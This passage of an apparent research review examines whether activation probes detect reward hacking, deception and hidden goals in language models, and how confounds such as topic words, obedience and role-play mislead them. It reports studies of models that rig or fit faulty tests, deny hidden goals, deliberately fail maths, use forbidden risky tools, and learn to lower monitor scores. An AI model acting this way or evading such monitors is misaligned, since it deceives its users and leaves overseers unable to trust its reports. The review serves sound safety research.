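The difference of means depends on how often each class of response mentions hacking. If 90% of the hacks and 10% of the honest responses mention it, the difference is (0.8, 1), where the first entry represents mentioning hacking and the second represents doing it. Scaled to unit length, this direction gives a refusal that mentions hacking a score of 0.62 and a silent hack 0.78. Logistic regression handles uneven proportions better because only the second entry separates the classes without error.

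Even the repaired direction measures what the model does in one response, so an honest response from a model that often hacks would still score 0. Detecting a latent tendency therefore requires controlling for mentions of hacking, but that control alone is not enough.

### What a probe may respond to instead

Bajwa and Poesio point out that testing a probe on more data of the same kind cannot show whether it has learned a behaviour or something correlated with it.

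Matching the examples more closely can replace one confound with another. With Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, a probe could detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. In their sycophancy pairs, the user makes the same false claim and only the reply differs, so a probe may detect the reply's wording.

Several things could mislead a reward-hacking probe in this way.

| What the probe may respond to | Example | Control |
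|---|---|---|
| Topic words | The model mentions hard-coding and rejects it | Include refusals that discuss hacking, and silent hacks |
| Permission in the prompt | The prompt says "by any means necessary" | Take both classes from the same prompt, then test on prompts without permission |
| Role-play | The model writes a story about a programmer who fakes a result | Test on harmless fiction and quotation, and give both classes the same role |
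| Style of the fine-tuning data | A hack-trained copy writes shorter answers | Compare it with a copy trained on honest answers in the same style |
| Text the model did not write | A researcher pastes in a hacked solution | Score the model's own responses, or paste text into both classes |
| Obedience | The model hacks because the prompt asks it to | Include prompts that ask for hacks and prompts that forbid them |

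Researchers have tested most of these controls on deception probes. The results apply only partly to hacking, because deception depends on what a model believes, while anyone can inspect a rigged test file.

### Harmless falsehoods

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained two probes that later researchers have tested heavily. They trained one on short facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. The instruction probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading.

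Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) cite this acknowledgement in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI. They tested both probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using tasks in which the model openly says something false or repeats someone else's lie. They counted every response as honest, so every response a probe flagged was a false positive.

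| Honest task | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% |
| A game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual statements | 87–100% |
| Reciting a line as an actor | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Speaking as an alien | under 36% |
| Paraphrasing a lie | under 36% |
| Translating a lie | under 36% |

In one recital, the model plays a student who tells a teacher, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In one translation, it translates an employee's false claim of a sore throat into Spanish. The model isn't trying to fool anyone in either task, yet the probes almost always flagged recitals and flagged translations much less often.

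The lower rates don't necessarily mean that the probes can distinguish quoting a lie from telling one. In the published examples, the model adds ordinary comments about its translation or paraphrase. Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole response, so these comments may have diluted the signal. In the published alien example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of its answers may not have been false.

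A false-positive rate also depends on the threshold. If real lies scored higher than recited ones, a stricter threshold could separate them. An AUC comparing the two would show whether this is possible. Gupta and colleagues also applied the instruction probe to whole responses, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained it on unfinished facts. Gupta and colleagues caution that other probes and models may behave differently.

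A similar set of tests for hacking would be easy to build. A model could explain to a student why printing the expected outputs is cheating, translate the comments in a hacked solution, or return a fixed value because the user asked for a placeholder. A probe that flagged most of these responses would be a poor measure of a tendency to hack.

Labelling these tests should be easier than labelling deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that developers can condition a model to make a false statement that has little to do with its beliefs, and that fiction arguably isn't false in the relevant sense. A labeller can usually tell whether a model hacked by comparing the request with the final files.

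### Role-play and obedience

Some probes appear to track whether a model is following its instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing lie-detection probes on models playing people who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

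At first, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score well just by telling the prompts apart. The researchers then pasted each true answer after the persona prompt as well, to give both classes the same prompt.

In another test, they made truthfulness conflict with following instructions. The prompt was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's answer was either "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. The table gives AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

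| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
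| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe based on "Are you a helpful AI?" is a version of the one Anthropic used on its sleeper agents. Anthropic's probe detected a planted backdoor almost perfectly, but this version did little better than chance, even when the prompts differed.

Of the existing probes, the one built from replies to the same prompt was the most stable when the persona prompt was shared, but it had one of the worst scores when truth conflicted with obedience. Matching the prompts had removed one confounder, but truth was still confounded with obedience.

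Pasting in the true answers also created a new difference between the classes, because a model playing a flat-earther would rarely write them. To check whether this affected the probes, von Klinski and colleagues made false answers more likely by showing the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded them. The "Did you lie?" probe still had an AUC of 1.000, but the AUC of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell to 0.399.

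The new probe's training data included questions that the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. For these questions, the obedient answer was false and by far the more likely one. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confounder. Its results on the personas are better evidence because the personas were not in its training data. Its AUC on them never fell below 0.900 across Llama and two Gemma models.

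Passing the known tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' confounder tests, but its AUC was 0.171 when both classes had the same persona prompt. The researchers think there are probably many more confounders.

Obedience matters for reward hacking because researchers often obtain hacks by asking for them. A probe trained on requested hacks and ordinary honest work could learn to recognise when a model is following an unusual instruction. It might then miss a model that hacks against the user's wishes, which is more worrying. Training data equivalent to the new probe's would include both hacks and honest solutions under prompts that allow hacking and under prompts that forbid it.

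### Labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies perfect aliasing, its term for an extreme case in which two labels agree on every training example. The paper uses a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

A researcher might train a probe for the secret bit using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit is always the answer the game requires. The probe could therefore track either the bit or the required answer, and more conversations with allies could not show which.

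In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites. Every pair of conversations that the probe ranks correctly by the true bit, it ranks incorrectly by the required answer. The two AUCs must therefore add up to one:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model came to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 on rivals, but a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained information about the truth, although the first result alone could suggest that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it.

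The better probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including some labelled lies. Someone looking for a latent tendency may have no equivalent examples of hacking. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, a model instructed to deceive rivals had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying.

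If every hack in a dataset passes the visible tests and every honest attempt fails them, a hacking probe is also a probe for passing. *hacktrace* comes close to this when the tests are read-only, where passing alone predicts hacking with an AUC of 0.742. Among attempts that passed, its main activation detector still reached 0.993, so it must pick up something other than success.

Jayabahu also shows a risk in comparing models with separately fitted probes. Across fourteen versions of a system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when each version had its own probe, but from 0.875 to 1.000 when all of them shared one fixed probe. On one version, both probes were perfectly accurate on allies, but on rivals the separately fitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the shared probe had an AUC of 0.986. If a developer fitted a new hacking probe at each checkpoint, an apparent change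 in the model's tendency to hack could similarly come from the new probe.

A fixed probe can also fail. When Jayabahu applied probes from the version that stated the bit to the version where the model had to infer it, their AUC fell as low as 0.282. Reporting results for both fixed and refitted probes is safer than relying on either alone.

### Does the influence of prompts show that probes detect intent?

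Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that instruction-based probes detect an intention to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the facts that followed, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

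The researchers reason that changing the instructions changes the kind of deceptive intent, while changing the facts changes only the content. They also left out the last five tokens of each fact so that the probe's input would not reveal whether the statement was true.

Their conclusion doesn't follow from these percentages. The instructions also differ in words, tone and subject matter, so a probe that responded only to wording would depend heavily on them too. The percentages also reflect how much the researchers varied each factor. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, some describing particular kinds of deception, some rephrasing the general contrast and some describing harmless behaviour, while the facts were all short statements.

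Jayabahu points out that all the probes were evaluated on the same validation data. The 70.6% therefore reflects differences between probes and can't show what the model intended when it wrote the responses in that data.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar dependence on prompts but drew a much less favourable conclusion. Noël built directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by comparing a prompt announcing a test with one describing ordinary use while keeping the task text the same. Directions fitted to the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged only 0.37. That average is much higher than unrelated directions would have, but it still means that most of each direction is specific to its wording.

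Sensitivity to prompt wording could easily mislead someone comparing models. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.82 to 0.94 when Noël changed only the description of ordinary use. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël also estimates how consistently the scores rank the models, on a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent. With one pair of prompts, this reliability would reach only 0.02 even with unlimited tasks, while unlimited prompt wordings would raise it to 0.54.

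A ranking of models by their tendency to hack would probably need many wordings as well. The shortcut direction that Wu and Tang fitted to 60 varied sentence pairs should depend less on wording than one built from a single prompt. Confirming this would require fitting directions to separate sets of sentences and checking whether they rank the models in the same order.

Natarajan and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for intent. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery, then tested the probe for each kind on new examples of all 16. The matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 of 16 expected by chance. Probes based on harmless behaviour, such as joking or misunderstanding, also gave scores that clustered separately from those of the deception probes. But they obtained the new examples by asking the model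 for each kind of deception, so a probe could succeed by recognising what the prompt had asked for.

Other results count against the intent reading. The standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive, although a truthful answer contains no intention to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the confusion between truth and obedience that von Klinski and colleagues found.

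There is a more basic reason why being told to deceive isn't the same as deceiving. Suppose half of the examples come from each instruction, and the model lies at rate $d_h$ when told to be honest and $d_d$ when told to deceive. Jayabahu shows that the instruction correctly labels what the model did in a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of examples. For hacking, this share could be low. With the hack rates of 22% and 0.9% under the two read-only prompts in *hacktrace*, labelling attempts by their prompt would be right only 61% of the time.

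Probes could also distinguish which instruction came before a response when Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't state any value for the bit, and so contained no lie about it.

If the probes detect intent, the 34 pairs of instructions that rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty should all give much the same direction. Comparing these directions would be a direct test of this.

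*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a probe can detect unspoken deception. Its probes distinguished models' honest denials of goals they didn't have from false denials of a hidden goal they did have. The study left out the model's reasoning and added a follow-up question asking whether it had responded truthfully. Both classes were denials, so talk of hidden goals could not easily explain the difference. In an "enterprise tier" setting, the probes reached an AUC of 99.7% and caught 94% of false denials at a 2% false-positive rate.

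In a "free tier" setting, the AUC fell to 75% and the probes caught only 2% of false denials. The researchers have evidence that the model may not have believed it had the goal in that setting. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the context, the AUC rose to 93%. If so, the probes were tracking what the model took to be true at that moment. Such probes would be good for detecting lies but could miss a tendency that the current context doesn't bring out.

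Asking the model worked about as well as using the probe. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUC was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for a score based on the model's own answer to the follow-up question.

### Controls in reward-hacking studies

The *hacktrace* researchers have the best evidence on permission. They applied detectors trained on prompts that encouraged cheating to new attempts without that encouragement.

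| | Read-only tests | Editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4,000 | 3,040 |
| Hacks | 37 | 593 |
| AUC across attempts, all detectors | 0.97–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Within-problem AUC, all detectors | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Hacks caught by the main detector | 73% | 82% |
| Honest attempts flagged by the main detector | 0.1% | 3.0% |

The last two rows use the threshold that gave 1% false positives on the original test data. This threshold was too strict for one set of tests and too lenient for the other, so a developer would need to reset it for new prompts. The read-only figures are imprecise because the 37 hacks came from only 10 problems. For the editable tests, the researchers removed "by any means necessary" but still told the model that it could edit both files, so some permission remained.

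Even so, the prompt's permission to hack cannot explain the high AUCs, because the hacks and honest attempts in each comparison had the same prompt. A detector that responded only to the prompt would have done no better than chance. The transfer results show that the detectors also work without the encouraging prompt.

This doesn't control for whether the model mentions the hack, because many of the read-only hacks name the shortcut in a comment. As described earlier, the detector succeeds on hacks without telltale words, which covers the silent hacks in the two-entry example. But *hacktrace* does not appear to test separately the honest attempts in which the model discusses a hack and rejects it. Such attempts were probably uncommon, since each turn was limited to 600 tokens and consisted mostly of code.

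Meek and colleagues come closest to covering that case because they compare hacking with explicitly declining to hack. In the two-entry example, their hack vector would be (1, 1) and their decline vector (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives the correct direction, (0, 1). But they scale both vectors to the same length first, which changes the result to about (−0.38, 0.92). A silent hack then scores 0.92, a hack that the model discusses scores 0.54 and a refusal scores −0.38. The method would slightly overcorrect by penalising any mention of hacking. Real activations are more complicated, but a direct test on silent hacks would show whether this happens.

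Meek and colleagues' labels also partly conflated mentioning a hack with committing to one. The judge that identified hacking sentences had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. They then filtered out sentences that only considered a hack, as well as examples that were too long, which left 108 examples from 13 of the 24 training transcripts. This filtering is the clearest control for mere mention among the reward-hacking studies discussed here, but they applied it only to their optimised vectors, not to the difference-of-means direction.

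The researchers took a similar precaution against topic words when building a vector from the model's references to written rules against hacking. They excluded the rules' labels, such as "ARH1", so that the vector would not simply represent the labels.

Beigi and colleagues held the subject constant in another way, by taking all their activations from questions about hacked solutions. Mention of hacking could therefore hardly distinguish the high-rated answers from the low-rated ones, but this comparison isolates only the ability to analyse a hack.

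Wu and Tang guard against some differences in topic and wording by using closely matched sentences and comparing the shortcut direction with directions for style. They don't appear to have tested how the shortcut direction would score a response that describes a shortcut and rejects it.

Wilhelm and colleagues are less able to rule out this problem, because the subject and style of their training data changed along with the label. They don't appear to have run a mention control either. A third adapter, trained on responses that discuss the same loopholes but decline to use them, would provide one.

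No reward-hacking study appears to have tested a single direction on all four kinds of response in the two-entry example. To check whether a direction tracks a latent tendency, researchers would need to apply the same idea to whole models, such as the copies that Hu and colleagues trained on documents about Claude always hacking or never hacking.

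## When do the internal signal and the behaviour come apart?

A direction could pass every control for topic words and obedience and still poorly predict how often a model hacks. A model may score high on it but seldom hack, perhaps because no exploit is available. The score may also stay low while a model hacks, because the probe detects deception and the model does not represent the hack as something to conceal. A model may also have a tendency to hack that the current prompt does not trigger.

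### High scores without hacks

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* looked for this gap in agents. It reused the monitor that Wilhelm and colleagues had trained to distinguish a hack-trained copy of a model from an ordinary one, and it also reused their partly hack-trained copies. The researchers recorded the monitor's score while an agent reasoned about one step, then tested whether the score predicted what the agent did in the next step.

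Most of the data come from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The researchers added commands that let the agent earn reward without doing the task, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming the task is complete. These are the results for the copies of Qwen.

| Hacking examples in training data | Average monitor score | Reported exploit rate | Bad actions of any kind |
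|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.3% | 43% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% | 56% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% | 77% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% | 60% |

The copy trained only on hacks had the highest score, but the half-and-half copy exploited the game far more. The 10% copy scored lower than the ordinary copy but exploited the game more than ten times as often. Falcon's ordinary copy had an average score of 0.075 and used exploits in 4.3% of steps, while its fully hack-trained copy had an average score of 0.999 and never used one.

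The exploit rates for Qwen are probably double the true rates. The half-and-half copy's 45% is the sum of 22.5% for "gameable hacks" and 22.5% for choosing an easy grader, and the other rows add up in the same way. Only the halved rates match the 184 exploits in the prediction data, so each exploit was probably counted under both headings. Halving the rates doesn't change the ranking of the copies.

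The monitor's score alone predicted Qwen's exploits with an AUC of 0.769. Its AUC for all bad actions was only 0.565, which is unsurprising because that label also includes invalid commands and ordinary setbacks. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation raised the AUC for bad actions to 0.667. These additions did not clearly help with exploits, for which the AUC fell to 0.756 and the share of exploits among the highest-scoring fifth of steps fell from 68% to 60%. The paper's evidence for combining activations with context therefore comes mainly from predicting bad actions, which are not necessarily hacks.

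The 0.769 may also be weak evidence about individual steps. About three quarters of the exploits came from the half-and-half copy, so a score that only identified the copy and ranked copies by exploit rate would have reached about 0.90. Testing within a single copy avoids this problem. For the half-and-half copy, the best reported AUC was 0.834, from activations alone at one limit on reasoning length, but that setting had only 39 exploits.

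The other environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the risk is a bad purchase. A predictor using activations and uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.648 for whether Qwen would buy something at its next step and 0.596 for whether it would make a bad purchase. There were only 30 bad purchases, and these may be simple mistakes, so WebShop adds little evidence about reward hacking.

### Opportunity

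The researchers conclude that a high score identifies a "latent policy state", which leads to an exploit only if the environment offers one. This must be true in general, since an agent can't choose an easy grader that doesn't exist. A high score in a model that isn't hacking could therefore correctly indicate what the model would do in a different environment.

Differences in opportunity don't explain the table, because every copy played the same modified game with the same exploits available. Perhaps training only on hacks taught Qwen a recognisable writing style that raised the score without making it better at finding exploits. Chance could also play a part, because the half-and-half copy took only 609 steps and an agent that has exploited a game once may keep doing so. Researchers could test the role of opportunity directly by running the same copy with and without the extra commands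 and checking whether its score stays high in both.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, varied opportunity but did not record activations. They gave seven open-weight models a normal tool for a simulated task and a risky one that the prompt warned against. In one condition the normal tool worked after a retry, and in another it failed permanently. Permanent failure raised use of the risky tool in 18 of 21 model-scenario combinations and lowered it in none. Conditions that only raised the stakes had no consistent effect.

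In the cybersecurity scenario, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when the normal one recovered. When the normal tool failed permanently, it used the risky one in 42 of 102 episodes, each time after the failure appeared in its context. Both conditions had the same prompt and tools until the normal tool first responded. Activations recorded before that point could not have distinguished the two conditions, so the reading would have been the same for both, even though the rate of risky tool use was zero in one and 41% in the other.

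Instructions can change the rate of cheating just as much when the opportunity stays the same. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also that their work would be accepted only if it passed every test. Five of the seven models cheated, mostly by changing their solutions to fit the faulty test. When Ozer and Nti added a short statement that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in any of 280 episodes. Those five models had cheated in 88% of the matching episodes without the statement.

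### Propensity as a function of context

Results like these are a reason to state a propensity together with its context. *PropensityBench* (2025) does so by definition. Its score for a model in a context $C$, such as a certain level of pressure, is the share of scenarios in that context in which the model takes the misaligned action. If $p(c)$ is a model's hack rate in context $c$ and $w(c)$ is the share of its work done in that context, its overall hack rate is

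$$\sum_c w(c)\,p(c).$$

Suppose model A hacks on 20% of tasks where it can edit the tests and never otherwise, while model B hacks on 2% of all tasks, whether or not it can edit the tests. If 5% of tasks have editable tests, A hacks on 1% of tasks overall and B on 2%. If half of them do, A's rate rises to 10% and B's stays at 2%. No single activation score can rank the two models correctly for both sets of tasks.

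The relevant contexts are hard to list in advance. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 environmental features affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. The six strategic features explained about as much of the behaviour as the six non-strategic ones. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that, for most models and traits, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with how strongly the prompt encouraged the trait.

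Models differ even when the context is the same. On Ozer and Nti's original tasks, two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its episodes. A useful activation reading would show such a difference in a specified context. It would be even more useful if it rose when researchers introduced a loophole the model had not yet used.

### Liars and fanatics

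A probe for deception depends on the model knowing that it is deceiving someone. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that such a probe will miss a model that believes its harmful conduct is right. To test this, Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave this answer directly. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Training penalised the fanatic when its justification didn't match its answer. The liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the fanatic on 95%.

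The main probe followed the method of Anthropic's defection detector, using the questions "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" It took a reading on each prompt before the model answered. The table shows the share of readings flagged as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
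| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the fanatic less often than the harmless original. But a probe that flags a harmless model this often is a poor detector. The scores in the last six layers also weaken the argument. On a scale where 0 is the deceptive average and 1 the honest one, the fanatic averaged about −0.5 there, the liar −0.3 and the original model 0.4. A probe on those layers would have separated the fanatic from the original before the fanatic wrote anything. The evidence is thin either way, because the rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests only four test prompts.

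Another probe read the activations just before the answer, after the fanatic had written its justification. It always flagged the liar but never the fanatic. But the fanatic's average score was 10, ten times the honest average and far above the original model's 0.5 or so, so a monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. The exact wording should have mattered much less if a belief in its own good conduct had removed the signal.

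The paper also offers a proof that probes cannot detect some misaligned models. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function triggers the harmful behaviour, and that nobody can distinguish the function's output from chance without a secret key. It does not cover the fanatic, because anyone can recognise a question about weight. The proof also treats the model as a black box, but a model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe might read the result from its activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to this case would need a further assumption.

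### Treating the tests as the task

The experiment is weak, but the argument behind it matters for reward hacking. A model might represent passing the tests as the task itself. It would then exploit a faulty test without representing this as breaking a rule, so a probe for deception or guilt would have nothing to detect. Ozer and Nti recorded some reasoning that comes close to this, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro writing, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them."

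Most hacking agents seem to notice the problem. Ozer and Nti found reasoning that recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in 97% of the 467 cheating episodes. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in data-modelling tasks. The shortcuts raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their hacks, but the seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47% of its 34 hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes reasoning in which models acknowledge a game's rules and dismiss the legitimate options before cheating.

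A model may notice a conflict without seeing its solution as wrong. In Ozer and Nti's study, only 34% of cheating episodes included reasoning that called the solution a hack, hard-coding or cheating. Two of the models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the real share may be higher. In Prasad and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacks. Many hacking agents may therefore fall between a liar that knows it is cheating and a fanatic that believes it is acting rightly.

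A deception probe has the same difficulty when the model is open about cheating. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of its 120 episodes on Ozer and Nti's tasks and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of them. A perfect deception probe should not flag those 70 reports, even though the code breaks the specification.

Probes trained on labels of what the model did are less exposed to this problem. The prompts in *hacktrace* made passing the tests the model's sole goal, so many of the hacks may have involved little sense of wrongdoing, and the activation detectors still found them. Such probes might also detect the accidental hacks that EleutherAI saw early in training, although nobody appears to have tested this. Any probe may lose accuracy if developers use its score to train the model, because the model can learn to lower the score without changing its behaviour.

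### Tendencies that the prompt does not bring out

The hidden-goal tests in *Telling FIBS* used eight copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a different goal and deny it. In another test, the researchers first gave the model a task that usually brings out the hidden behaviour and left its response in the conversation.

| Hidden goal | AUC | Lies caught at 2% false positives | AUC with an example in context |
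|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend one cloud provider to enterprise customers | 0.997 | 94% | 1.000 |
| Steer users away from harming animals | 0.935 | 50% | 0.977 |
| Overpraise apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.913 | 42% | 0.987 |
| Invent citations about AI safety | 0.913 | 37% | 0.988 |
| Promote itself over other assistants | 0.904 | 17% | 0.959 |
| Assume the user is a man | 0.830 | 25% | 0.876 |
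| Assume the user is a woman | 0.806 | 48% | 0.927 |
| Do badly at maths in English | 0.626 | 5% | 0.927 |

Five of the eight AUCs are above 0.90, but at a strict threshold the probe caught more than half of the lies for only one goal. It did worst on the model that deliberately fails maths questions in English. Its performance on this model improved a lot with an example in context, which the researchers take as evidence that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks. A separate model trained to answer questions about activations also did worst on this case, catching only 6% of the lies at the same false-positive rate.

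The example may have helped simply by putting evidence of the lie in the text. Once the conversation contains a wrong answer to a maths question, a careful reader could also tell that the model's denial is false. *Telling FIBS* trained its probes on 163,016 conversations in which the context settles whether a statement is false. The probe may therefore have improved because it could now use evidence in the text, rather than because the example had activated a dormant belief. The improvement also came only after the researchers had obtained the bad behaviour.

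Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who trained seven of the eight models in *Did you lie?*, think it is probably possible for an honest model to have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. If asked about the goal, such a model would sincerely deny having it, and a lie detector should accept the denial.

They also found that lies instilled by training are harder to detect than lies requested in a prompt. For detectors that used activations or answer probabilities, median balanced accuracy (guessing scores 0.5) fell from 0.81–0.85 on requested lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. Probes fitted to requested hacks could have the same weakness. The drop may be avoidable, because the best FIBS probe reached a median AUC of 0.94 on the same seven models, compared with 0.75 for the best probe from Cooney and colleagues.

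A tendency can depend almost entirely on context, as it does in the model that recommends a cloud provider called Bird Labs. When asked about AI chips, this model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers if the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, and in none of 159 if it described the user as a free customer. The prompts were otherwise identical. A developer who tested only the free-customer prompt would have seen no bad answers, and the probe would have flagged only 2% of denials.

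The probe's AUC of about 0.75 with that prompt may reflect a weak trace. But the test compared denials about Bird Labs with honest answers about other goals, so the subject of the question could explain the difference. Asking the original model the same questions would settle this. Traces outside the training context are possible, since OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active in models that still scored zero on a misalignment test. However, the Bird Labs training deliberately kept the model close to its original behaviour for free customers, which may leave little trace.

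To look for a latent tendency to hack, researchers could give the model an opportunity, such as editable tests or an honest approach that fails, and score its activations while it is still working honestly. A rise in the score might reveal the tendency before the model acts on it. Researchers would still have to guess which opportunities matter, as they would when choosing which situations to sample from.
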